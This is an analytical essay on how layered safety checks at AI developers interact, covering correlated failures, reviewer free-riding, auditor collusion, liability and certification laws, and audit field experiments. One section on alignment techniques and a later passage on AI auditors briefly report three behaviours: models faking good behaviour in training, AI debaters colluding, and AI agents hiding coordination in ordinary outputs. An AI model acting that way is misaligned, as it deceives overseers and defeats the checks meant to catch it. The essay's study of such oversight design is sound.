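This calculation assumes that an objection from either check can stop a release. Suppose instead that leaders stop a release whenever review and audit both object, but not when only one does. The company then stops 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of flawed releases. If it used to stop every release that review objected to, adding the audit has halved the share of flawed releases it stops, from 0.6 to 0.3.

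Leaders might still want both checks to flag a model before they hold it up, because checks also raise false alarms. If each check independently flags 10% of sound models, the company holds up 19% of them when one flag is enough and 1% when it requires both. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) analyses this trade-off for committees. A committee that requires more members to approve a project accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. The choice of who should have a veto therefore depends on false-alarm rates as well as detection rates.

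### Checks that miss the same flaws

Independence is usually an optimistic assumption. If two checks have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss with probability

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

The first term is the joint miss rate if the two checks miss independently, and the second corrects for correlation between their misses. With miss rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the square root is about 0.245, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.12 and raises the joint miss rate from 0.20 to 0.32.

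| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Gain from adding the audit to review | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.82 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| 0.82 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.50 |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes that these miss rates allow. In the top row the audit catches everything that review missed, and in the bottom row it catches only flaws that review had already caught. At a correlation of 0.5 the audit still catches half of all flaws on its own, so someone looking only at the audit's record could not tell that it adds just 0.08 to the share of flaws caught.

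Checks run by separate teams do not necessarily fail independently. The best-known demonstration comes from software, where engineers had hoped to gain reliability by running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million test cases.

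Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Their individual failure rates imply fewer than 130 such tests if failures were independent. About half the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and some programmers checked for only one of these. The shared faults all appeared in programs from both universities, so common teaching does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and when they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were strikingly similar. They cautioned that they had studied versions of only one small program, and that several versions might still be more reliable than one, though less reliable than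 they would be if failures were independent.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes Eckhardt and Lee's model of this idea. In the model, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input x, and it is larger for harder inputs. The same model can be applied to checks for flaws, with θ(x) as the probability that a check misses flaw x. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and a check misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and it misses 70%. Its average miss rate is 40%. A second check of the same kind, made by a team that has never met the first, has the same rates. If the two checks' misses were independent across all flaws, their joint miss rate would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. It is actually the average of 0.1² and 0.7², which is 0.25. The excess of 0.09 is the variance of θ, so it disappears only if every flaw is equally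 hard to find.

A second check avoids this problem if it is weak on different flaws from the first. If it misses 70% of the flaws that are easy for the first check to find and 10% of those that are hard, both checks miss only 7% of all flaws, which is lower than if their misses were independent. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied closely related models to fault-finding methods and concluded that the value of using several depends on a subtle interplay between what each does well. For a developer, this favours adding an auditor with different methods over a second team of reviewers, even if the second team catches more flaws on average.

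### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers pay particular attention to one source of correlation, the common-cause failure, in which a single condition makes several safeguards fail at once. In a cascade, by contrast, one failure causes the next. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the shared cause into two parts, either of which engineers can address. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a bad specification or a maintenance error. The coupling factor is whatever the safeguards have in common that exposes them all to that fault, such as the same software, staff, procedures or location.

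When engineers know the specific causes of shared failures, they add each one to the model of the system. For the remaining causes, they most often use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common part, βλ, where β is the fraction of the component's failures in which all its redundant partners fail too.

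Consider two identical sensors, either of which can shut down a plant, and suppose that engineers test them at intervals of τ. A sensor's chance of having failed grows steadily to about λτ just before the test, and averages λτ/2. The chance that two independent sensors have both failed grows with the square of the time, which averages out at a third of its final value. The probability that neither works when the plant needs them is therefore about

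[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

If λτ is 0.02, one sensor is out of action 1% of the time, and two independent sensors are both out 0.013% of the time. If β is 0.1, both are out 0.11% of the time, more than eight times as often, and the common cause accounts for nine-tenths of that. Adding more sensors would reduce only the part due to independent failures. A β of 0.1 is the top of the range for sensors in a checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508. Rausand and Lundteigen note that critics find the checklist's scores somewhat arbitrary.

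The same limit applies to checks on a model. In the earlier example, review and audit would have a correlation of 0.5 if a shared cause hid 29% of flaws from both and they otherwise missed flaws independently. If the same flaws are also hidden from every check the company adds, the joint miss rate cannot fall below 29%, no matter how many checks there are.

If two checks can fail from a shared cause, the failure of one is evidence that the other failed too. When inspectors find a deficiency in one component of a nuclear plant, analysts who follow the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method also adjust the probability that redundant components will fail with it. Likewise, a developer that learns its review missed a flaw should have less confidence in its audit. If the review misses flaws at a rate of 0.4, the audit at a rate of 0.5, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the chance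 that both miss a flaw is about 0.32. The chance that the audit missed a flaw that the review missed is then 0.32/0.4, or about 0.8.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Writers on AI safety mostly call this reasoning "defence in depth" or the Swiss cheese model, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) traces to James Reason. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The model does not specify how often that happens.

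Dung and Mai show how much the benefit of using several safeguards depends on whether their failures are independent. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.0000000001. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the probability is 0.1, and the nine extra safeguards add no protection. In that case, a single safeguard that failed one time in a hundred would be ten times safer than all ten combined.

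Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods: training on human ratings of a model's outputs, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. They judge that these three share five weaknesses. All three could fail if capabilities reached extreme levels or jumped suddenly, if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer were about as hard as producing it. None reliably prevents training on a narrow, bad task from making a model behave badly in other areas, and all depend on good behaviour carrying over from training to new situations.

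Other techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering alters the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It doesn't depend on honest debaters, but a model that became deceptive early in training might fool it. Dung and Mai therefore see promise in combining the two, if they prove compatible. They argue that research should often favour a technique whose failures are unlike the others', even if it fails more often. The earlier example of a review that misses 40% of flaws shows why. Adding an independent check that misses 50% of flaws leaves 20% undetected. Adding a check that misses only 30% leaves 30% undetected if the review misses all of those flaws too.

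Dung and Mai's comparison is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Its entries are judgements, and some are inconsistent. For example, they concede in the text that iterated amplification, in which people break tasks into parts for weaker AIs, may be prone to deception and collusion, but their summary table lists it as prone to neither. Knowing that two techniques share a weakness also doesn't establish how often they fail together. If both are vulnerable to sudden jumps in capability, that depends on how likely such a jump is and how surely it would defeat each of them. Dung and Mai also compare only training and design methods, leaving out safety evaluations and the organisations that carry them out.

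### What review and audit have in common

For organisational checks, the useful part of this work is the search for coupling factors, the most obvious of which is shared data. If the review committee and the auditor both read the developer's own test results, a test that never provoked the dangerous behaviour will mislead them both. An outside auditor removes this coupling only if they can also run new tests.

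Checks can also fail together because they share tools, especially now that developers use AI models to examine AI models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues of 224 programming problems, in which programs written by different AI models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. If review and audit both rely on similar models to read transcripts, their failures probably overlap to some extent too. An evaluator that works for several developers, as happened in 2026, could miss the same kind of problem at more than one company.

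Review and audit can fail for the same reason when one executive sets the budget and scope of both. This is an argument for having internal audit report to the board, regardless of how many flaws it finds. Deadlines are a harder common cause to remove. A rushed launch may leave too little time for either check, and an external auditor who has to finish before the launch is under the same pressure.

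Deadlines also affect the chain, where correlation helps rather than hurts. Suppose detection succeeds 80% of the time, and escalation and action each succeed half the time. The company stops 20% of flawed releases if escalation and action fail independently (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5), but 40% if they always fail on the same releases (0.8 × 0.5). For given average success rates, a chain stops more flawed releases when its steps fail on the same releases than when they fail on different ones. But a deadline will usually lower those averages too, so this is not a reason to want one.

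*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends separating safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations, much as engineers separate redundant equipment. But Rausand and Lundteigen observe that some industries avoid diverse equipment because it adds complexity and makes maintenance mistakes more likely. A developer with few safety specialists may also be unable to staff two different kinds of check well.

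A developer could test whether its checks tend to miss the same flaws by planting known flaws in test versions of a model and recording which ones each check misses. If review misses 40 of 100 and the audit misses 50, about 20 should escape both if the misses are independent. If 32 escape both, the correlation is about 0.5. The test would probably understate how many flaws escape both checks, because people can plant only the flaws they have thought of, and they may well share the reviewers' blind spots.

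## How people respond when checks are combined

People's behaviour can change how well a check works, but the arithmetic of combined checks treats each check's success rate as fixed. A reviewer who knows that an auditor will examine the same model may look less carefully, and an auditor may keep quiet about problems to stay on good terms with managers. Economists have modelled both responses, as well as how liability for harm affects a company's precautions. Liability matters here because some new laws let a company use an outside check in its defence when someone sues.

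### Free-riding among reviewers

Suppose each reviewer of a model loses 10, perhaps in reputation, if a dangerous flaw gets through. A careful look takes time and effort worth 3 to the reviewer and catches the flaw with probability 0.8. A reviewer working alone will look carefully, because the expected gain of 0.8 × 10 = 8 is more than 3, so the company catches 80% of flaws.

Now add a second reviewer, and suppose that neither can see what the other does. If both always looked, they would catch 96% of flaws. But when one is certain to look, the other can help only with the 20% that the first misses. A look then gains 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which is less than it costs. If the two behave alike, each must therefore look only some of the time. Let p be the probability that each looks. The other reviewer misses the flaw with probability 1 − 0.8p, and looking is worth exactly its cost when

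8(1 − 0.8p) = 3

This gives p = 0.78. Each reviewer misses 37.5% of flaws and both miss about 14%, so together they catch about 86%. With three reviewers, each can rely on two others, so the bracket is squared and p falls to 0.48. The three together catch fewer flaws than one reviewer working alone would.

| Reviewers | How often each looks | Flaws caught if all always looked | Flaws caught when reviewers free-ride |
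|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 78% | 96% | 86% |
| 3 | 48% | 99% | 77% |
| 10 | 13% | Almost 100% | 66% |

Two reviewers would be substitutes even if both always looked, with an interaction of 0.96 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.64. Free-riding lowers the interaction to −0.74.

The game also has equilibria in which the reviewers behave differently from one another. In one, a single reviewer always looks, the others never do, and nobody gains by changing. The company then catches 80% of flaws however many reviewers it appoints. With three reviewers, there is also an equilibrium in which two share the work as before and the third does nothing, and the company catches 86%. So the model does not predict a single detection rate for three reviewers, but none of these rates is close to 99%.

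Reviewers stop free-riding if they have enough at stake. With two reviewers, a second look raises the chance of catching the flaw by 0.16, so both will always look if each stands to lose more than 18.75 when the flaw is missed. Reviewers at an AI developer may have much less at stake than that, relative to the effort of looking, because most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

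### Redundant guards and agencies

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might produce less security, for three reasons. The first is shirking, as in the game. The second is common-mode error, especially the danger that a guard secretly works for the attackers and can defeat the other guards' efforts. If 1% of recruits are such insiders, a force of 10 has a 9.6% chance of including at least one, and a force of 20 has an 18.2% chance. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks.

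All three could happen at an AI developer. Every auditor with access to a model's weights is another person who could leak them, and leaders might approve a more dangerous release because more people had checked it.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Common-mode error could make the system less secure as guards were added. Shirking made the system inefficient and worsened the effect of common-mode error, but overcompensation alone did not make adding guards backfire. A simulation can show only that Sagan's reasons are consistent, because the modeller chooses how much guards shirk.

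Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* added other ways that adding guards might do harm, such as making them feel less like valued members of a team. Interviews with guards suggested that some American nuclear plants had such problems after regulators ordered more security. But Bunn pointed out, as Sagan had acknowledged, that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards might still bring a large benefit.

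*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader deciding how many agencies should have the same task. Redundancy can help when the agencies' aims differ from the leader's, but it helps less when even one agency largely shares the leader's aims, because that agency would have done the work alone and can now leave some of it to others. By the same reasoning, a developer gains less from duplicating a conscientious review team than from duplicating one it does not trust.

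### Named responsibility, blind checks and separate remits

A company can reduce free-riding by penalizing each reviewer for the flaws they miss, even when a colleague catches them. Suppose the penalty is 10 per missed flaw. Each reviewer then gains 8 by looking, regardless of what the colleague does, so both look and the company catches 96% of flaws.

This works only if the company can find out who missed what, and an audit can provide that information. Suppose reviewers lose 10 when an audit finds a flaw they passed, but nothing when the flaw escapes everyone. The audit catches half of all flaws, independently of the review. Without it, the reviewers have no reason to look and catch nothing. With it, a careful look, which catches 80% of flaws, reduces their expected loss by 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4, so they look, and the two checks together catch 90%. The interaction is 0.9 − 0 − 0.5 = +0.4.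 The same audit would be a substitute if the reviewers were already diligent, but here it is a complement because it gives them a reason to look.

Blind checks are a less reliable way to prevent free-riding. The reviewers in the game already cannot see each other's work, and they free-ride because they know that a colleague exists. Still, letting the second reviewer see whether the first has looked can make matters worse. The first can then safely do nothing, knowing that the second will have to look, and detection in the game falls to 80%. Hiding findings also stops one reviewer from copying the other's conclusions, but it prevents an auditor from using the reviewers' notes to decide where to look, which was one way for two checks to become complements.

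Reviewers with separate remits cannot rely on each other to catch flaws. If one examines cyber risks and another biological risks, each is the only reviewer of an area and catches 80% of the flaws in it. That is less than the 86% caught by two reviewers who both examine everything, but more than the 77% caught by three, and it takes less effort than either arrangement. The risk is that some flaws fall outside every reviewer's remit.

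### Auditors who side with management

An auditor may do the work and then hide the result. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Tirole modelled an owner who employs a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence, which they can conceal but not forge. The agent can bribe the supervisor to conceal it, either with cash or, if the agent is a manager, with a promotion or a larger budget. To get honest reports, the owner must pay the supervisor enough to make reporting worth at least as much to them as silence.

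Kofman and Lawarrée extended this idea in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) by adding a second auditor. The internal auditor is cheap and well informed but may collude with management. To deter this, the owner can occasionally use an external auditor, who is independent but costly.

For example, suppose an internal audit costs 2 and finds 90% of serious faults, while an external audit costs 8 and finds only half of them, because the external auditors know the company less well. If a fault is reported, the responsible manager loses 20. If the internal auditor hides the fault and an external audit then finds it, the manager still loses the 20, and the manager and internal auditor together lose another 60, for instance because both lose their jobs.

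Let q be the share of clean internal reports that the company sends for external audit. A hidden fault is found with probability 0.5q, so the two expect to save 20(1 − 0.5q) by hiding the fault and to lose 60 × 0.5q in penalties. Hiding it stops being worthwhile when q reaches 0.5, so the company has to send half of all clean reports for external audit.

| Share of serious faults reported | Internal auditor willing to collude | Internal auditor always honest |
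|---|---|---|
| Internal audit alone | 0% | 90% |
| External audit alone, half the time | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Interaction (percentage points) | +67.5 | −22.5 |

The combined arrangement finds far more faults and costs at most 6 per release, less than an external audit of every release. The sign of the interaction depends on whether the internal auditor would otherwise hide faults, which outsiders can hardly observe. Pooling companies with honest and dishonest auditors in one regression might give an average interaction close to zero, even if the interaction is large at every company.

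This result depends on the penalties. If the further penalty were 10 instead of 60, collusion would be worthwhile even if every clean report went to an external auditor. The result also assumes that the external auditor is honest. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), organisations paid by the audited party carry out most third-party audits of algorithms today. The paper ranks audits from least to most independent: self-review, a second team in the same reporting line, an outside firm paid by the company, and an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access.

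AI auditors can favour the party they audit without being bribed. The same paper reports evidence that an AI judge prefers text like its own, and that groups of AI agents can hide coordination in ordinary outputs. Penalties that deter a human auditor do nothing to reduce an AI judge's preference for text like its own, and may do little to prevent hidden coordination.

### When control weakens motivation

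Many people who work on safety care about it for its own sake, and extra rewards or controls can weaken that motive. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) explains this without assuming that people dislike money or supervision. In its model, a manager knows something that an employee does not, such as how tedious a task is or how capable the employee is, and the employee treats the manager's choice of reward or control as a clue to what the manager knows.

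Suppose an engineer takes pride worth 6 in running a thorough safety test. The burden of the effort is either 2 or 8, and the engineer thinks these equally likely. The expected burden is 5, so the engineer runs the test without extra pay. Now suppose the manager offers a bonus of 1. If engineers have learned that managers offer bonuses only for tedious tests, this one will conclude that the burden is 8. Pride and the bonus together are worth only 7, so the engineer declines. A bonus of more than 2 would be enough, but the engineer would then expect one for similar tests in future.

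Staff monitoring can have the same effect. If managers monitor only the people they distrust, an engineer who is monitored learns that the manager distrusts them, and may stop doing any work that the monitoring does not record. Monitoring then replaces personal commitment, and if the monitoring is light, the company may end up with less care than before.

Bonuses and controls need not weaken motivation if employees have no reason to infer from them that the work is unpleasant or that managers distrust them. An engineer who has run a test fifty times already knows how tedious it is, so a bonus only adds to the reward. A log of everyone's access to model weights, including executives' access, does not single anyone out. A control that the law requires does not show what managers think of their staff. Monitoring models also reveals little about managers' trust in employees, unless managers use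 the records to judge employees. A developer that wants to add controls without weakening motivation should therefore prefer general rules to targeted ones, and explain its reasons if it monitors only one team.

### Liability and safety rules

Companies also respond to liability, which makes them pay after someone has been harmed, and to safety rules, which require precautions beforehand. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) showed that the two can be complements when companies are unsure what standard of care a court will apply. Policy writers had generally treated them as substitutes. When the standard is uncertain, liability alone may lead companies to take too little care. A safety rule can correct this even if it requires less than the ideal level of care, because liability can induce the rest.

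A simplified example gives the same result. A developer can take basic, moderate or thorough care. Thorough care always satisfies a court, but a developer that takes less care expects to pay for only 30% of the harm, because victims often cannot prove their case.

| Care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Expected damages | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 120 | 36 | 36 |
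| Moderate | 20 | 60 | 18 | 38 |
| Thorough | 37 | 20 | 0 | 37 |

With liability alone, the developer chooses basic care because its total cost, 36, is the lowest. With the rule alone, which requires moderate care, it takes moderate care. With both, the rule excludes basic care and thorough care costs less than moderate care, so the developer chooses thorough care. Liability alone prevents no harm, the rule alone prevents 60, and together they prevent 100, which is 40 more than the sum of their separate effects (an interaction of +40). If the rule had required thorough care, liability would have prevented no further harm.

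AI products complicate this, because one company often builds on another's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that making the provider of the underlying model liable for accidents directly increases investment in safety but also indirectly reduces it. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety costs. In one case, the provider charges the firms that use its model higher fees, and nobody's investment changes. These results depend on the assumption that safety costs are linear, so they are better evidence of what could happen than of what is likely.

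A weak safety rule can let one company free-ride on another's safety work, much as one reviewer free-rides on another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a general developer that builds a model and a specialist that adapts it. If a weak rule applies only to the specialist, the general developer can invest very little in safety, knowing that the specialist must bring the product up to the minimum. In one worked case, the final product is less safe than it would be with no rule. Rules that bind both companies can avoid this free-riding.

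Companies that use AI can also free-ride on each other's checks. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), when one company verifies an AI system's work, others benefit from the resulting precedents, tools and knowledge. The company that did the checking bears its full cost, so companies check too little whenever liability is imperfect. The paper treats strict liability, compulsory insurance and required audit trails as different ways to make companies bear the risks they create. If this is right, these measures are partly substitutes, since a company that already bears the whole cost of its accidents has less need for another incentive.

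Audits can also make penalties more effective. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a game in which an AI vendor chooses how auditable to make its system, the customer chooses how closely to monitor it, and a regulator can penalise harm only with usable evidence. Independent audits in this game raise the chance of obtaining that evidence, so they act like detection in the earlier deterrence example. Whether they complement or replace heavier penalties therefore depends on how close the vendor already is to complying.

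### Certification as a defence in court

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those certified would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm) when customers misuse their models.

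Ball's main reason is that a central regulator would probably adapt too slowly. Several private bodies could compete, try different methods, and help developers share safety information without breaking antitrust law. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that later sponsored California's SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, likewise wanted independent experts to set standards that could keep up with the technology.

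In the example, suppose certification requires moderate care and gives complete protection from liability. A certified developer spends 20 on care and pays no damages, which is cheaper than any other choice. Under liability alone, the developer would have taken only basic care, so certification lowers expected harm from 120 to 60. But if the law already required moderate care and left liability in place, the developer would have taken thorough care. Certification then raises expected harm from 20 to 60, because it removes the liability that gave the developer a reason to do more than the law required.

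Lawmakers have become more cautious about such protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions of the Californian bill. The first offered an affirmative defence, under which a developer could escape liability by proving that its model was certified when the injury occurred. A later version offered a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The law California enacted on September 9, 2026, contains neither. Under that law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, and no developer has to have one.

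Connecticut also gives verification a limited role in court. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a state department will run a pilot with up to five verification organisations. The provisions take effect in October 2027, and the pilot ends in March 2031. Verification can serve as evidence only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, and only for risks that the verifier had state approval to assess. A developer cannot use it against the attorney general or a state agency.

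| Law or proposal | What certification does for the developer |
|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Protects it from tort liability for customers' misuse |
| SB 813, early version | Provides a defence to claims for injury or property damage |
| SB 813, later version | Creates a presumption of reasonable care that the injured person can rebut |
| SB 813, as enacted | Counts as relevant but not conclusive |
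| Connecticut pilot | Counts as evidence in some private lawsuits, never in state enforcement |

Connecticut also attaches conditions that may make verification and safety work reinforce each other. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026) explains that a developer cannot use the evidence if it acted recklessly, materially misled the verifier or failed to make a correction that the verifier required. This gives developers a reason to act on the verifier's warnings. The pilot also requires verifiers to have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, which matters because an audit can go out of date quickly.

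Even the weaker rules may reduce care, depending on how courts treat the evidence. In the example with a rule requiring moderate care, suppose certification at that level lowers the share of harm the developer expects to pay for from 30% to 20%. Moderate care then costs 20 + 12 = 32, less than the 37 for thorough care, so the developer stops at moderate care, just as it would with complete protection. Neither state's law specifies how much weight a court must give the evidence, and nobody can yet measure the effect.

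BSA, a software industry group, argued that California's framework might favour particular methods before they had matured. It also warned that people might come to expect verification by a state-designated body even where another form of accountability would work better. Fathom emphasised that Connecticut's scheme was voluntary and that experts would lead it. Voluntary schemes have a selection problem, since the developers that choose verification may already be the safest, or may be those that most want protection in court.

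### Who chooses and pays the certifier

The main objection to these schemes is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives certifiers a financial reason to be lenient. The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, although the bill would require outside audits of the largest developers and require the auditors to report to federal overseers.

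California's law addresses part of the problem. A verification organisation may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. An auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, because a developer can pay a strict auditor in full and choose another one next year. In the collusion example, the external auditor would then be open to the same influence as the internal one, and external audits could no longer keep the internal auditor honest.

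Brundage and colleagues observe that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies an auditor would examine. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, described in the next section, tested a different way of choosing and paying auditors.

A penalty for bad certification could counter a verifier's incentive to be lenient in order to win repeat business. Connecticut's consumer protection commissioner may remove a verifier if a model it approved causes the harm the verifier was meant to assess and that harm reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's methods. But this penalty may come too late for rare catastrophes, since a lenient verifier could collect fees for years before anything went wrong.

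AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance because an insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay the resulting claims, which gives it a reason to inspect carefully and charge safer developers less. But insurers compete for customers, and may find it cheaper to defend a claim than to prevent an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that insurers have sometimes used legal arguments to help policyholders escape liability. It contends that no-fault liability, under which victims do not have to prove carelessness, generally complements regulation by insurance because it leaves less room for such arguments. Insurers then have more to gain from preventing accidents.

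## Controlled experiments on audits, monitoring and rewards

Whether two practices are complements or substitutes in a theoretical model can depend on its assumptions about how people behave. Experiments replace those assumptions with measurements, provided the experimenter compares the right groups.

### Four groups and a large sample

The interaction formula has four terms, so a researcher needs four groups, one with audits alone, one with incentives alone, one with both and one with neither. This is the simplest factorial design. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, so the researcher can put their results straight into the formula. If the incentives-only group is missing, the researcher can measure what incentives add to an audit but not what they add without one, and so can't calculate the interaction.

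The design also needs many more participants than a test of a single practice, because the interaction is estimated from four group averages, each with its own sampling error. With N participants and outcome variance σ² in every group, the difference between two groups of N/2 has variance 4σ²/N, while an interaction estimated from four groups of N/4 has variance 16σ²/N. Detecting an interaction as large as the single practice's effect therefore takes four times as many participants, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many.

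For an outcome that occurs about half the time, a researcher needs about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 10 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an interaction of 10 points requires about 3,100 participants, and detecting one of 5 points requires about 12,500.

Many researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the interaction is zero. They estimate each practice's effect by averaging over people with and without the other practice, which is more precise but misleading if the practices interact. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2019) found that 19 of 27 factorial experiments in leading economics journals had left out the interactions. More than half of the results lost statistical significance once the interactions were included. So a study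 described as factorial in its title may not have measured interactions well.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The best-known field experiment on auditing concerns factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit from an auditor they choose and pay. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking the required samples at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking them all.

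Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants of the relevant class in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random 233 of these, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
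- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The repeat readings, or back-checks, showed that auditors under the old system greatly underreported pollution. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of back-check readings were above it. Across all pollutants, audit readings were within the limit 29 percentage points more often than back-check readings at the same plants. The reform reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of particle readings in the new audits were just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

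In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They too reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed system than at those in the old system. Because the same firms reported differently under different terms, finding more honest auditors may not be enough to fix auditing.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of plants. The experiment cannot show how much plants would have cleaned up if the regulator had ignored the reports, because it did not vary the penalties.

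The experiment also cannot show which of the four changes were necessary, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them as a package and compared all of them with none. They argue that the changes are complementary. In their view, higher pay without back-checks would be easy to undermine with side payments, and back-checks without random assignment would leave auditors wanting a reputation for leniency. Both arguments are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them. One change alone could have produced the same pollution figures. Duflo and colleagues offer some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but it rests on the change between the two years, when auditors had also gained experience of the back-checks.

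They also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the probability of an audit was reasonably high. This is what we would expect if higher pay works by giving people something to lose, but the study was not a randomised trial.

The regulator changed its rules before the effects of the individual parts had been tested separately. *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, published by IGC, the research centre that helped to fund the study, reports that the regulator issued new guidelines in January 2015 with random assignment, fixed or centrally paid fees and random checks, but it does not list the bonus for accuracy. If the bonus produced much of the effect in the second year, the adopted scheme will be weaker than the tested one, though the experiment does not show by how much.

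### Better audits and more inspections

The researchers ran a second experiment that included the same plants and did create the four groups. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of government inspections at a random half of 960 plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Of the 473 plants in the audit study, 120 had neither change, 120 had only extra inspections, 116 had only reformed audits and 117 had both.

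The *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* reports the interaction in a table included to check whether inspections had effects at pollution levels other than the legal limit. The table's estimates imply the following shares of pollution readings within the limit.

| | Usual inspections | Extra inspections |
|---|---|---|
| No audit reform | 61.4% | 65.1% |
| Reformed audits | 64.3% | 64.3% |

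Extra inspections added 3.7 percentage points where audits were unreformed and nothing where they were reformed. The estimated interaction of −3.7 points suggests that the two are substitutes, but its standard error is 3.5, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10.6 to +3.3. That range includes strong substitution, no interaction and fairly strong complementarity. The estimate also draws on plants outside the audit scheme, so the unreformed group is not purely the randomised comparison group.

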